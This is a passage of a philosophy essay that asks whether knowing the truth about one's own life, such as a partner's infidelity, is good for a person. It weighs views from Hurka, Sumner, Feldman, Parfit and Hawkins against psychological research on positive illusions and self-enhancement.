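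According to Kauppinen, Kagan thinks that false beliefs are robustly bad, and worse when they are also unjustified. *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (Mathison 2018) reports that Kagan says this most clearly about false beliefs held against the evidence, such as a creationist's belief that the Earth is young. Anna's belief isn't like that, because her husband has left her no evidence of the affairs. A wife who explained away one hotel receipt after another would be in a worse state than Anna, although both would have the same false belief.

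Hurka seems to have held two different views. Kauppinen reports that Hurka wrote in 2020 that a false belief is no worse than having no belief on the subject, unless it is also unjustified. But Mathison describes a 2010 paper in which Hurka treated false beliefs about one's own place in the world as a real evil, and true beliefs about it as at most a small good. He thought the opposite was true of science, where knowing the laws of nature is a significant good but being wrong about them is not much of an evil. Aristotle's mistakes about physics, for instance, did him little or no harm. Hurka may have changed his mind, or he may not have meant the 2020 claim to cover beliefs about one's own life.

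The 2010 view gives facts about one's own life the special importance that the generality measures leave out. It also fits how people tend to feel about such facts. Few people who are right about their marriages count this among the great goods in their lives, but many would think it terrible to be wrong.

The earlier numerical example gave a true belief 3 points and a false belief none, which treats a false belief as only the absence of a good. The other rows of this table use equally arbitrary figures for the other views.

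| | True belief | No belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief is only a lack | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| False belief is an equal harm | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| False belief is a much greater harm | 1 | 0 | −8 |

The difference affects how much Delphine would lose by hearing the truth. As before, her happiness is worth 5 points and her unhappiness would be worth −5. If false belief is only a lack, her total falls from 5 to −2 when a friend tells her. If it is an equal harm, her total falls from 2 to −2, and if it is a much greater harm, only from −3 to −4. If the harm were slightly greater still, she would gain by being told.

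An example of Hooker's makes the large penalty look too severe. Amir lived three hundred years ago, on the other side of the world from his sister Nur. Her letters led him to believe that she had a happy family, many friends and interesting activities, and he took great joy in this. In fact she was lonely, poor and miserable, and Amir died without finding out. Hooker argues from this case that joy can benefit someone even when it rests on a false belief. The false belief could still have harmed Amir as well. But if the harm were large enough to outweigh the joy, he would have been better off never hearing from his sister, which seems wrong.

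Mathison also discusses Kieran Setiya's proposal that, other things being equal, it is better for people when their evidence points towards the truth. This would explain why Anna seems unlucky even though she has reasoned well, since her husband has arranged for the evidence to mislead her. Mathison thinks that reliable evidence is only useful, while using reason properly is good in itself. On that view, the deception has not stopped Anna from reasoning well, so her misfortune must lie in something else.

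### What price is the truth worth?

The views discussed so far all give truth some value, at least as part of something larger. In *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, Wrenn argues that a belief's truth has at most the smallest possible value in itself, and probably none. He tests this with *pointless* truths, such as the ratio of Smiths in Smithville, Tennessee, to Joneses in Jonesboro, Arkansas. Believing a pointless truth does us no good, except perhaps because it is true.

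Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch think that even pointless truths are good to believe, though they are rarely worth the effort of finding out. Kvanvig points out that a being who knew everything would seem closer to the ideal than one who knew only what was important. Wrenn replies that a value we can detect only when no sacrifice is required is hardly worth mentioning. If something is good, there should be some sacrifice it would be a mistake to refuse to make for it. Someone who wouldn't give up a bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa* cares too little about beauty. But refusing to endure a ten-minute headache to learn a billion pointless truths is not a similar mistake. Wrenn thinks the best explanation is that the truth of those beliefs adds nothing to their value.

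Another explanation is that each new truth adds less than the one before. Wrenn sets this aside in a note because he thinks the intrinsic value of one true belief shouldn't depend on how many others a person has. Hurka would disagree, since he thinks the value of knowledge depends on how its parts are related. Wrenn's assumption would also rule out Hawkins's threshold, above which further knowledge of one's own life adds nothing.

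A defender of the knowledge thesis can agree that truth alone is worth nothing and still hold that it becomes valuable when it concerns an important part of the believer's own life. Wrenn's test is hard to apply to this claim because important facts about our lives are nearly always useful or upsetting to know.

The closest we can get to testing this is probably a deathbed case. Suppose a dying man could find out whether his missing daughter is alive, but finding out would give him a ten-minute headache and he would have no time to contact her. If he said the answer wasn't worth a headache, most people would be shocked. So it does seem that he ought to accept some pain in order to know, which isn't true with the Smiths and Joneses. But people would probably be shocked by how little he cares about his daughter, and that may make him a bad father without making him mistaken about his own interests.

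### Mistaking usefulness for worth

Hedonists have to explain why so many people feel the truth matters for its own sake. Roger Crisp and others suggest that we mistake the usefulness of knowledge for intrinsic value. This is a *debunking* explanation, because it accounts for a belief without assuming the belief is true. Wrenn, who isn't defending hedonism, describes three ways we could come to value truth for its own sake even if it had no intrinsic value.

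Knowing the truth might seem good in itself because caring about truth is good for us. Caring about truth leads to useful discoveries, and many people enjoy finding things out, so it is easy to confuse the value of their satisfaction with the value of the truth. Another possible explanation is conditioning. People come to like things they regularly encounter alongside something good, which is why advertisers surround products with pleasant images. True beliefs often accompany success, so we may come to like them even when they bring no benefit. John Stuart Mill explained the love of money for its own sake in a similar way.

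The third possibility draws on the idea that belief aims at truth. Truth may then be like checkmate in chess, which isn't good in itself but can seem to be while you are playing. Anyone who thinks about their own beliefs will regard false ones as failures, whether or not they do any harm.

The conditioning explanation applies especially well to life knowledge. Few things are more useful to know than whether you can trust your partner or whether your business is solvent. Someone who has needed to know such things for fifty years may well still want to know them on their deathbed, when the knowledge is no longer useful. We would expect people to feel strongly about Anna and the businessman whether or not knowledge is valuable in itself, so the strength of those feelings is not good evidence that it is.

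Wrenn reasonably concludes that our feelings about truth are weaker evidence of its intrinsic value than they seem, because we can explain why we would value truth even if it had none. This doesn't show that truth lacks intrinsic value, but it does mean that a defender needs some other argument. A defender can also argue that the same explanations threaten other goods, since friends and achievements are very useful too, and we might have come to value them for their own sake in the same way. Hedonists may welcome this, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the value of friendship to explain the deception cases and then dismisses the value of knowledge as a product of conditioning.

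Kraut gives a different account of what we admire in people who seek knowledge. Aristotle was wrong about much of biology, but his curiosity was a fine quality of mind, and Kraut thinks developing it was good for him. If so, some of what we value in knowledge doesn't depend on truth. This is plausible for science, where a false theory may take years of careful thought, but much less so for Anna, whose trust in her husband, however reasonable, was not an intellectual achievement.

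Hedonists also argue more directly, by asking whether knowledge would be good for a person who didn't enjoy it and had no desire for it to continue. Parfit reports that they answer no and conclude that its value must lie in our liking it. He replies that this assumes a whole is worth only the sum of its parts. Knowledge and enjoyment might be worth a great deal together, even if knowledge is worth little or nothing without enjoyment, and much of our enjoyment is worth little or nothing without an object such as knowledge. This reply defends the value of knowledge against the hedonist only for people who want it.

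## Can knowing be good for someone who does not care to know?

Some people would rather not know the truth about their lives, and others don't mind either way. An objective list theorist can say that knowing would still be good for them. This is harder to say on a *subjective* theory, according to which people's own attitudes determine what is good for them. Hawkins leans towards subjective theories but also finds the knowledge thesis plausible, and admits that the two are difficult to combine.

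### Would the happiness survive the truth?

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) asks whether reality is always better for us than illusion. He imagines a milder experience machine, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, which people could visit for an evening and then leave. He thinks it would be "excessively puritanical" to insist that such an evening must be worse than a real one. But people who discover that they were wrong about their achievements, or about what others felt for them, are often hurt and angry. Sumner takes this to show that they cared how things really were in those parts of their lives. He thinks a good theory of well-being should leave it to each person to decide how much reality matters.

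In his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, Sumner turns this idea into a test of whether a person would still be happy if they knew the truth. If they wouldn't, their happiness counts for less, and how much less depends on how much the truth would matter to them. Mathison reports that Sumner rejects a flat truth requirement, which would reduce the value of any happiness that rests on a false belief, partly because of his own religious faith as a young man. When he stopped believing in God, he didn't conclude that his happy years as a believer had gone less well than he had thought.

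Suppose Anna would call the last twenty years a sham if she learned about her husband's affairs. Her happiness then loses much of its value. Her friend Greta, whose husband is just as unfaithful, would say on finding out that she had enjoyed her marriage anyway, so her happiness keeps its full value.

As Hawkins notes, the test never requires anyone to know anything, so learning the truth would do Greta no good in itself. It would do Anna no good either, because the test has already lowered her well-being to the level it would have if she knew. Mathison finds this result implausible. He imagines the deceived businessman telling a bartender that he has just discovered everything, and the bartender answering that he is no worse off than the day before. Mathison suggests applying only half the discount until the person finds out. The businessman would then lose something by being deceived and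 something more by discovering it, but the discovery still wouldn't benefit him. Sumner's theory is therefore a version of the unknown-events thesis, and it rules out the knowledge thesis.

This causes a problem elsewhere in Sumner's theory. He criticises desire theorists for counting events that never affect a person's experience, and thinks that nothing can make our lives better or worse without affecting our experience. Yet on his test, the affairs lower Anna's well-being without affecting her experience at all. He could reply that only experiences have value for us and that the facts determine how much value each one has. That view is consistent, but anyone who holds it can no longer object to the very idea of a harm that the victim never notices.

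The test also gives very different results for people who don't mind the truth and people who mind it and would rather not hear it. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, imagines a businessman who doesn't want to learn certain things about his life because they might spoil his happiness. Petersen expects that more people would then hesitate to say that his life isn't going well. But he avoids the truth because it would upset him, so his happiness probably fails Sumner's test, regardless of what he wants to know.

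Another of Petersen's cases suggests that happiness can benefit someone even if it would not survive the truth. You have time to visit only one of two dying men. The first would be very happy to see you because he thinks you like him. You don't, and would go only to ease your conscience. If he knew that, he would say your visit had done nothing for him. The second man knows why you would come and would enjoy the visit a little. Sumner believes that only well-being matters morally, so if the first man's happiness isn't well-being, you have no reason to take it into account and should visit the second man. That conclusion is hard to accept. Sumner could avoid it by discounting the first man's happiness only partly, and Petersen notes that Sumner himself mentions this possibility.

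### Women who found out

Philosophers usually have to guess how a deceived person would respond to the truth, but some women in Britain have learned that their long-term partners were undercover police officers spying on political groups. The NZ Herald reported that at least 21 officers had intimate relationships with more than 36 women over about forty years. Some of the couples discussed marriage, and some had children.

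One of the women, known publicly as Lisa, spent six years with the officer Mark Kennedy. They went hiking, cooked together and visited her family. The NZ Herald describes these as sincere milestones for her and details of a false identity for him. Another, Helen Steel, had planned a future with a man she knew as John Barker before he disappeared. He was an officer whose real name was John Dines. Steel told The Independent that this was "institutional sexism", not the work of one rogue officer, and that officers had passed on to one another the practice of tricking women and exploiting them for sex or as cover.

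Her description supports Sumner's view that the truth can completely change how someone sees a relationship that once made them happy. But it doesn't show how much the happiness was worth at the time. Women who speak to journalists or a public inquiry are mainly describing what the police did to them, and someone can condemn that without thinking every holiday was worthless.

They may not have a settled verdict on those years, either. In June 2026, the chair of the Undercover Policing Inquiry asked Steel to consider whether Dines might have had genuine feelings for her. Lisa (2026) responded that the women had been answering this point for 15 years. She called the question insensitive at best, since Steel had been grappling for about 30 years with the emotions it raised. She also objected that prosecutors had cited "genuine feelings" in 2018 as a reason not to charge another officer.

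Sumner's test depends on how someone would judge their life if they had all the relevant information. For some of these women, that information may include what their partner felt, which they have no reliable way to find out. The test may still have an answer in such a case, but no one can say what it is.

Even full information might not settle how good a period of someone's life was. Petersen describes someone who learns the truth about a happy period and decides it was worthless. Years later, with the same information but different values, they decide it was good after all, and they might change their mind again. Petersen points out that Sumner doesn't say which judgement has authority. If the latest one always does, how well someone's life was going at thirty can depend on their opinions at sixty.

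An officer may also have deceived a woman who still doesn't know. On Sumner's test, her happy years are worth less if she would disown them if she learned the truth, but she loses nothing further by never finding out. On the knowledge thesis, she does lose something further, because she is still wrong about someone who was a large part of her life.

### Misery that rests on a mistake

If happiness counts for less when it rests on a mistake, unhappiness presumably should too. Sumner wrote in 1996 that his account of unhappiness would mirror his account of happiness, but according to Mathison, Sumner has since come to think the matter is more complicated. Mathison gives the example of Frank, who loves Jim, wrongly believes that Jim doesn't love him, and becomes seriously depressed. The truth would delight Frank, so the test seems to imply that he is doing much better than he feels. Mathison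 thinks Frank is just as badly off as he would be if Jim really didn't love him.

Petersen makes a similar objection with a case in which a stranger points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, but you had never felt worse in your life. Petersen argues that Sumner can't say you were badly off while the terror lasted, because it rested on a false belief.

Sumner can answer both objections by separating how people would feel about the news from how they would judge the past. Frank would be overjoyed to learn that Jim loved him, but he would probably still say that the months before had been dreadful. You would be relieved to hear that the gun was a toy, but you would still think those ten seconds had been just as terrible. If the test uses people's informed judgement of the time itself, it gives the right answer in both cases. It also explains why false happiness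 and false misery seem so different, since people often disown happiness that came from a deception but rarely disown misery that came from a mistake.

This reading also helps with Mathison's example of Tina, a runner who is pleased to finish fourth in an Olympic race. She doesn't know that officials are about to disqualify all three runners ahead of her for doping. If the test is how she would feel about the news, she already has the well-being of a delighted gold medallist. If the test is how she would later judge the hour after the race, she would presumably say she had been quite happy.

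An earlier suggestion of Sumner's has more trouble with misery based on a false belief. In 1992 he considered saying that you can enjoy a game of tennis only if you are actually playing one, and can suffer from losing your job only if you have lost it. The experience machine then couldn't provide the enjoyments that make up well-being. But someone who wrongly thinks they have lost their job can feel as wretched as someone who has, and a theory of well-being has to count that wretchedness somehow.

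Mathison's judgement about Frank is a problem for other views besides Sumner's. In the earlier numerical example, a person who is loved but believes otherwise scores −5 on the knowledge thesis, while a person who is unloved and knows it scores −2. The mistaken person is worse off because they lack a true belief. Their scores also differ on the two theses about events, and are the same only if nothing but pleasure counts. So anyone who thinks Frank would be exactly as badly off whether or not he is mistaken has to agree with the hedonist here. A defender of the knowledge thesis can accept that Frank's depression is equally bad in both cases and say that his mistake is a further misfortune. Many people would find the mistaken Frank's story sadder, but perhaps only because he could have been happy with Jim if he had known.

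### Discounting pleasure in falsehoods

Greta's case will persuade some readers that Sumner leaves too much to the individual. They may say that if she is wrong about her marriage, her life is going less well than she thinks, even if she wouldn't care. The philosopher Fred Feldman has described a theory that gives this result, *truth-adjusted hedonism*. It holds that only pleasure is good for us, but that pleasure taken in something false is worth less than equal pleasure taken in something true. Mathison explains that the reduction is the same for everyone who is equally mistaken, whether or not they would mind.

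Suppose pleasure in a falsehood counts for a quarter of its normal value. Anna gets 8 units of pleasure from her husband's supposed faithfulness and 4 from her garden. Her total is 2 + 4 = 6, whereas a wife with a faithful husband and the same pleasures has 12. Greta also scores 6 if she has the same pleasures as Anna. If someone tells Anna the truth and her 8 units of pleasure turn into 8 units of pain, her total falls to −8 + 4 = −4.

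On truth-adjusted hedonism, truth makes a pleasure count for more but has no value without the pleasure. If Greta took no pleasure in her husband's faithfulness, being wrong about it would not be bad for her. The mother with dementia has forgotten her children, so she has no beliefs about them, true or false, to take pleasure in. On this theory, losing the enjoyment they gave her is bad for her, but forgetting them is not bad for her in itself.

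It is often unclear what someone is taking pleasure in. When Anna enjoys dinner with her husband, the food is real and so are his jokes. Mathison distinguishes taking pleasure directly in a belief from taking pleasure in something else because of a belief, as when someone enjoys playing the piano only because they think they could have been a professional. If the discount applies only to pleasure taken directly in a false belief, it leaves out most of what Anna enjoys on these evenings. If it also covers pleasures that depend on a false belief, it affects nearly everything she enjoys about her marriage. The size of the discount presumably has to vary too, since a runner who thinks she came nineteenth when she came twentieth is much less badly mistaken than the businessman.

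Feldman admits he has "no clear intuitions" about pain taken in something false. If false pains also counted for a quarter, 8 units of misery over Jim would lower Frank's well-being by only 2, which understates how bad his depression is for him. Mathison thinks truth makes no difference to how bad a pain is. He points out that discounting false pains would make crying at an invented story less bad for the viewer than crying equally hard at a true one, even if the viewer couldn't tell whether the story was true. A truth-adjusted hedonist can discount only false pleasures, but then has to explain why truth should matter for pleasure and not for pain.

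### Fitting happiness and Amir

In 2022, Mauro Rossi and Christine Tappolet proposed a stricter theory, which Hooker discusses at length. They define happiness as a broadly positive balance of emotions, moods and sensory pleasures, and well-being as *fitting* happiness. Someone who is afraid of a dog experiences it as dangerous, and the fear is fitting if the dog is dangerous. Similarly, Anna's joy in her marriage is fitting only if the marriage is good in the way it seems to her when she feels the joy. On this theory, unfitting joy adds nothing to her well-being.

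Hooker doubts that every pleasant state can be fitting or unfitting in this way. Someone can feel euphoric about nothing in particular, and enjoying the taste of coffee doesn't seem to involve any view of its value. His main objection is the case of Amir, who took great joy in what he thought was his distant sister's happy life and died without learning that she was miserable. The joy was unfitting, but it still seems to have made Amir's life better for him.

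Rossi and Tappolet partly concede this in a footnote. They say that unfitting joy is still pleasant and that enjoying a pleasant feeling is fitting, so Amir's joy can add something to his well-being. They even allow that a life in the experience machine would contain some well-being. Hooker thinks it is artificial to separate Amir's joy from the pleasure he takes in it, and that by conceding this they give up most of what made their theory distinctive. He seems right about the second point, because if unfitting happiness adds to well-being, the theory is much closer to truth-adjusted hedonism.

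Hooker limits his conclusion about pleasure in falsehoods to pleasures that aren't sadistic. Another of his characters, Randolph, is jealous and vindictive, and enjoys falsely believing that an old rival is miserable. Hooker leaves open whether cruel pleasures benefit the person who has them.

Amir's case is strong evidence against theories that give false happiness no value. It is less useful for deciding between discounting false happiness and accepting the knowledge thesis, because both allow that his joy did him some good. To tell these apart, suppose Amir had a brother who read the same letters, believed them and felt nothing. The brother has no joy to discount, so on truth-adjusted hedonism he loses nothing by being wrong. The knowledge thesis in its simplest form implies that he loses as much as Amir. Few people would feel he has lost much. Hawkins's version of the thesis could explain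 this, because it covers only the important facts of a person's life, and a sister he cares nothing about may not be an important part of his life. But then what is important for him depends partly on what he cares about.

### Wanting not to be deceived

Desire theorists make a person's well-being depend on what that person cares about. On Parfit's Success Theory, people who want not to be deceived are worse off if they are, even if they never find out. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* compares this to an exiled parent who can't get news of the children. Unknown to the parent, mistakes in the children's upbringing have left one unemployable and turned another into a petty thief. The parent wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't, so on the Success Theory this is bad for the parent. A child's death in an avalanche would not be bad for the parent in the same way, because it wouldn't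 be a failure in the parent's own life.

The exiled parent has failed whether or not the news ever arrives. Wanting not to be deceived is also different from wanting to know. Ruth doesn't know that her oak wood is gone, because the letter telling her was lost at sea. Even if she strongly wants not to be deceived, that desire is satisfied, since nobody has deceived her. On a desire theory, the missing news would be good for her only if she wanted to know what happened to the wood.

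Hooker makes a similar distinction with the example of Shweta, who wants to believe that she is beautiful. If she believes it, she has what she wants, and a desire theorist must say that this benefits her even if the belief is false. She probably also wants her beliefs to be true, so if this one is false, she is worse off in one way. But if she doesn't care whether her beliefs are true, then on this theory the falsehood doesn't harm her.

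Parfit's version of the theory can sometimes count knowledge as good even for someone who doesn't want it yet. Parfit argues that we should consider the preferences people would have had if they had chosen differently. If Parfit would be mildly glad to have gone to a party, but very glad to have stayed at home reading *King Lear*, staying at home would give him a better evening. Suppose a man has no interest in reading his late father's diaries. He won't mind if he never reads them, but if he did, he would be very glad to know what his father had really thought of him, though some of it would hurt. On Parfit's approach, reading them would be better for the man even though he doesn't care to know.

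Parfit adds a restriction because otherwise we could benefit people too easily, by giving them new desires and then satisfying them. He imagines someone who gets you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure and then supplies it every morning. You would satisfy a strong craving each day without being any better off. Parfit therefore favors counting only people's preferences about whole parts of their lives, or about their lives as a whole. The man with the diaries still benefits from reading them, but only if he would prefer, considering his life as a whole, to have read them.

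The Success Theory also counts people's past desires, which helps it explain the case of the mother who has forgotten her children. She doesn't want to remember them now, but for most of her life she would have hated the thought of forgetting them. A desire theorist can say that her dementia has frustrated one of her strongest past desires.

### Does caring include wanting to know?

Hawkins suggests a more general way for subjective theories to include life knowledge. Life knowledge is mostly about the people and projects a person cares about. Caring about something includes wanting to see and appreciate it. It also includes caring what happens to it, which makes you want to know how it is doing. Hawkins thinks that someone with no interest in the facts about a thing probably doesn't care about it. If so, nearly everyone wants to know about the things that matter most to them. They may not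 notice this desire, but a desire theorist can count unconscious desires too.

The argument explains why the truth about Anna's marriage matters more to her well-being than to a neighbour's, which Hurka's and Kauppinen's accounts of knowledge couldn't do. Anna has cared about the marriage for twenty years, and the neighbour presumably hasn't.

Many people go to great lengths to learn about those they have loved. Five women whom the undercover officers deceived wrote a 2022 book about the officers, *Deep Deception*. Its subtitle, as given in *Mark Stone undercover*, a page on the Police Spies Out of Lives website, which publishes the women's accounts, describes them as the women who uncovered the truth. The women also had practical reasons to find out, so their efforts don't show that they wanted the truth for its own sake, but those efforts fit Hawkins's picture of what caring involves.

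The argument is harder to apply to someone who cares but dreads the answer. Suppose Ruth's letter arrives after all. She has heard about the storms, guesses what the letter says, and puts it in a drawer unopened. She still cares about her oak wood as much as ever. Hawkins discusses a similar person, who fears that a project has failed and actively wants not to know. On Hawkins's view, this person has two conflicting desires, so learning the truth would be good for them in one way and bad in another. If Ruth's desire to know has strength 4 and her desire not to know has strength 6, opening the letter satisfies the first and frustrates the second, for a net value of −2. Hawkins accepts results like this and thinks the value of knowing about one's life is often mixed.

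Even in Ruth's case, the knowledge thesis and Hawkins's revised desire theory differ on what counts against opening the letter. On the knowledge thesis, only the pain of the news and any other bad effects do. On Hawkins's theory, the mere fact that Ruth wants not to know does too. People who care more about something may also dread bad news about it more, so knowing is not necessarily better for those who care most.

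An opponent can go further and deny that Ruth wants to know at all. She wants the trees to be standing and would love to hear that they are, but that is a desire for good news, not a desire to know whatever the news may be. Much of our interest in how things are also comes from wanting to help. Parents want to know whether a child is ill partly so that they can call a doctor. Ruth is too old to replant the wood, so she could still care about it but have no use for the news.

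Keeping the letter doesn't show whether Ruth wants to know what it says. She may keep it because part of her wants to read it, or because throwing it away would feel like admitting that the trees are gone. We would learn more by supposing she had nothing to fear because she knew that the news, whatever it was, would make her no less happy. If she then opened the letter, she probably wanted to know all along and was too afraid. If she left it in the drawer, it would be hard to say that she had any desire to know, though she might still care about the trees.

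Most people in her position would probably open it. That would show that, on a desire theory, it is usually good for people to know about the things they care about, but not that caring must include wanting to know. Hawkins says only that a complete lack of interest in the facts is good *evidence* of not caring. The argument also implies that knowledge is good for Asta, a bereaved mother who wants a truth that may devastate her, and Hawkins doesn't accept that conclusion.

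The argument doesn't apply to people who don't care at all. One example is the man who learns, with complete indifference, that his children love him. If he doesn't care about his children, he has no hidden desire to know about them that comes from caring, and if he would never come to be glad of the news, Parfit's hypothetical preferences can't explain how it benefits him either. If his life seems to be missing something, the most obvious thing is love for his children, which he doesn't gain by learning that they love him. The knowledge thesis in its simplest form implies that knowing this fact about his life is good for him even though nothing in him responds to it, which is one of the least attractive things about the thesis. On a more modest thesis, life knowledge would be good in itself only for people who care about what they know. That thesis would still apply to Anna, and to Ruth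 with her unopened letter.

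## Do flattering illusions make people better off?

People who care about something don't always see it clearly. Parents tend to overrate their children, and most people rate themselves above their colleagues and their fellow drivers. If such mistakes make people happier, then knowing the truth about oneself means giving up some happiness, and a defender of the knowledge thesis needs some idea of how much. Psychologists have argued about this since 1988, and much of the debate has been about how to tell an inflated opinion of oneself from one that is high but accurate.

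### Taylor and Brown's three illusions

In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), Taylor and Brown challenged the view, then dominant in psychology, that mentally healthy people see themselves accurately. They argued that most healthy people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. They used "illusion" to mean a lasting error in one direction, not an occasional mistake.

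Taylor and Brown's main evidence for inflated self-views was that most people consider themselves better than average. *The costs and benefits of positive illusions* reports that 94 per cent of American professors rated themselves better than their colleagues, and 80 per cent of drivers thought they were above average on several important characteristics. Most people can be better than average, although Taylor and Brown call this logically impossible. If a few terrible drivers cause most accidents, for example, most drivers have fewer accidents than the average. But that can hardly explain the professors' ratings. If "better" means better than the typical colleague, at most half of them can be right, so at least 44 of the 94 per cent are wrong, though the figures don't show which ones.

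The evidence for the other two illusions came partly from gambling experiments, in which people felt they had more control over dice they threw themselves. In surveys, people thought they were more likely than their peers to enjoy their first job or have a gifted child, and less likely to have a car accident or fall ill.

Depressed people seemed more realistic. In one experiment, observers watched students do a group task and rated how friendly, warm and assertive each was. The students rated themselves more favourably than the observers did, but the self-ratings of depressed people were closer to the observers'. Mildly depressed people also tended to judge their control over chance events more accurately, though not in every experiment.

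Taylor and Brown argued that illusions are good for people, citing evidence that confident, optimistic people are happier, that people in a good mood are more helpful, and that people who expect to succeed work harder and longer. Someone who overestimates their chances may try more often and so succeed more often. Taylor and Brown admitted that the evidence linking illusions to happiness was largely correlational. In one of the few experiments, people felt better after a laboratory task if the researchers had led them to take credit for success and blame the task for failure. But someone's mood after such a task is very different from how well their life is going. Most of the other evidence was about people with high self-esteem, some of whom presumably had good reason to think well of themselves.

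### What the observers thought

Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder reached the opposite conclusion in 1995. They compared people's descriptions of their own personalities with ratings by trained examiners or friends. In two groups that researchers had followed for years, those who rated themselves more favourably than the examiners did had poorer social skills and worse psychological adjustment, both five years earlier and five years later. In a laboratory study, such people behaved in ways that were likely to put others off. The psychologists suggested that accuracy may be essential to mental health.

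Colvin and Block criticised Taylor and Brown's 1988 article. In *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (1994), Taylor and Brown replied that their critics had focused on three pages about how common illusions are, and had treated those pages as the argument that illusions help.

The 1995 results have a more serious problem. Suppose an observer dislikes Karl and rates him low on both leadership and adjustment. Karl's own leadership rating will look inflated by comparison, so inflation will seem to go with poor adjustment even if Karl's view of himself is accurate. Using different observers for the two ratings doesn't fully solve this, because someone who really is unpleasant will get low ratings from both.

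Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* by combining many studies. Three of the studies measured how much people inflated their self-ratings by subtracting observers' ratings, and also relied on observers to judge how happy or depressed those people were. In these studies, more inflation was associated with worse adjustment (a correlation of −0.17). In 29 studies that used observers' judgements of adjustment but avoided this mistake, the correlation was +0.12.

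Taylor and colleagues (2003) also compared self-ratings with other people's ratings, and concluded that self-enhancers were well adjusted and well liked. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, writing on the blog Replication Index, finds this unconvincing because the study had only 92 participants, only 55 of them had a friend who rated them, and none of the measures of illusion correlated significantly with the friends' ratings of mental health.

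### High opinions and inflated ones

Observers are not the only possible benchmark. For some abilities, researchers can use a test instead. Suppose they ask people how good they are at reasoning and then test them. Call the self-rating S and the test result R. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement*, recommend predicting happiness from both at once:

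happiness = b0 + b1·S + b2·R

Here b1 is the difference in predicted happiness between two people of equal ability (R) whose self-ratings (S) differ by one point, and b2 is the difference between two people with equal self-ratings whose ability differs by one point. A self-view is more inflated the further S is above R, so inflation grows when S rises and R stays the same, or when R falls and S stays the same. If inflation itself goes with happiness, both changes should go with greater happiness, so b1 must be positive and b2 negative.

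An example shows why both conditions are needed. Omar rates his reasoning at 8 out of 10 and scores 8. Lena also rates hers at 8 but scores only 4. Priya rates hers at 4 and scores 4. The table gives their predicted happiness under three sets of made-up coefficients, with b0 = 2 throughout.

| | Omar (accurate, high) | Lena (inflated) | Priya (accurate, low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the self-view matters (b1 = 0.5, b2 = 0) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
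| Inflation helps (b1 = 0.5, b2 = −0.25) | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Ability helps too (b1 = 0.5, b2 = 0.25) | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Lena is happier than Priya in every row, so a researcher who compared only these two would always conclude that inflation is good for people. But Lena is happier than Omar only in the middle row. In the top row they are equally happy, because happiness there depends only on thinking highly of yourself, whether or not you are right.

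Older methods can't distinguish these rows. Many researchers subtracted R from S and checked whether the difference correlated with happiness. If S and R have the same spread and a correlation of r, the covariance between that difference and happiness is proportional to (b1 − b2)(1 − r), which is positive whenever b1 is larger than b2, as it is in all three rows. Other researchers predicted each person's self-rating from their ability and treated the remainder as inflation. The covariance between that remainder and happiness is proportional to b1(1 − r²), which doesn't depend on b2.

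The newer test has had critics too. Joachim Krueger and colleagues objected in 2017 that b1 − b2 has the same fault as the old difference scores. Humberg and colleagues agree, but point out that their test also uses the sign of each coefficient. In 2021 Klaus Fiedler argued that the test goes wrong when the data contain a suppressor effect, in which including one predictor strengthens the apparent effect of another. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues reject this criticism too in *The true role that suppressor effects play in condition-based regression analysis*.

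Even a perfect test of this kind wouldn't settle Priya's question. She can't easily change her ability, but she might come to think better of it. In every row of the table, she would be happier if she saw herself as Lena does, assuming that the self-view causes the happiness. But unlike Omar, she can't have an opinion of her reasoning that is both flattering and true. So even if the test found that only the self-view matters, people like Priya would still give up some happiness by being honest with themselves.

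### What the larger studies found

In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) compared six hypotheses in five studies with 2,823 participants. Some hypotheses were that high or inflated self-views help or harm people, and others were that accuracy or a slight overestimate is best. The simple equation can't represent the last two, because its predictions can only rise or fall steadily as S increases. The researchers therefore used a more flexible method that allows happiness to peak where self-view matches ability, or slightly above that point.

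They looked at reasoning ability and vocabulary, and at six measures of how well people were doing, personally and socially. A high self-view best predicted most of these measures, as in the top row of the table. Overestimating oneself mattered in a few specific cases. The evidence generally went against the ideas that an accurate self-view is best and that a slight overestimate is best.

Joyce He and Stéphane Côté of the University of Toronto ran a similar test of five hypotheses. One, according to The Varsity's *Self-insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019), was that people do best when their self-views match their abilities, so that they can be confident in their strengths and aware of their weaknesses. The study found little support for any of the five, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*. People with low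 ability and a lot of unwarranted confidence reported being especially satisfied with their lives, careers and relationships. The researchers hadn't predicted this and want more research before anyone relies on it.

The largest review is the one by Dufner and colleagues, which covers 299 samples and 126,916 people.

| How researchers measured personal adjustment | Association with self-enhancement | Number of studies |
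|---|---|---|
| People's own reports | 0.18 | 237 |
| Other people's reports | 0.12 | 29 |
| Mental health experts' reports | 0.25 | 6 |
| Later adjustment, allowing for earlier adjustment | 0.14 | 10 |

The association was similar for men and women, older and younger people, and Americans and East Asians. It was also small, as a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in how happy people say they are.

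Most of the studies didn't check people's self-views against anything, but relied on, for example, narcissism questionnaires or how favourably people compared themselves with others. The 25 that used an outside benchmark gave a similar correlation of 0.20, which Dufner and colleagues take as evidence that the benefit comes from self-enhancement and not from real ability. But their recommended method removes the part of the self-rating that ability predicts, and what is left reflects only b1. We would therefore expect this result if Lena were happier than Priya but no happier than Omar, which fits the 2019 finding that a high self-view is what matters.

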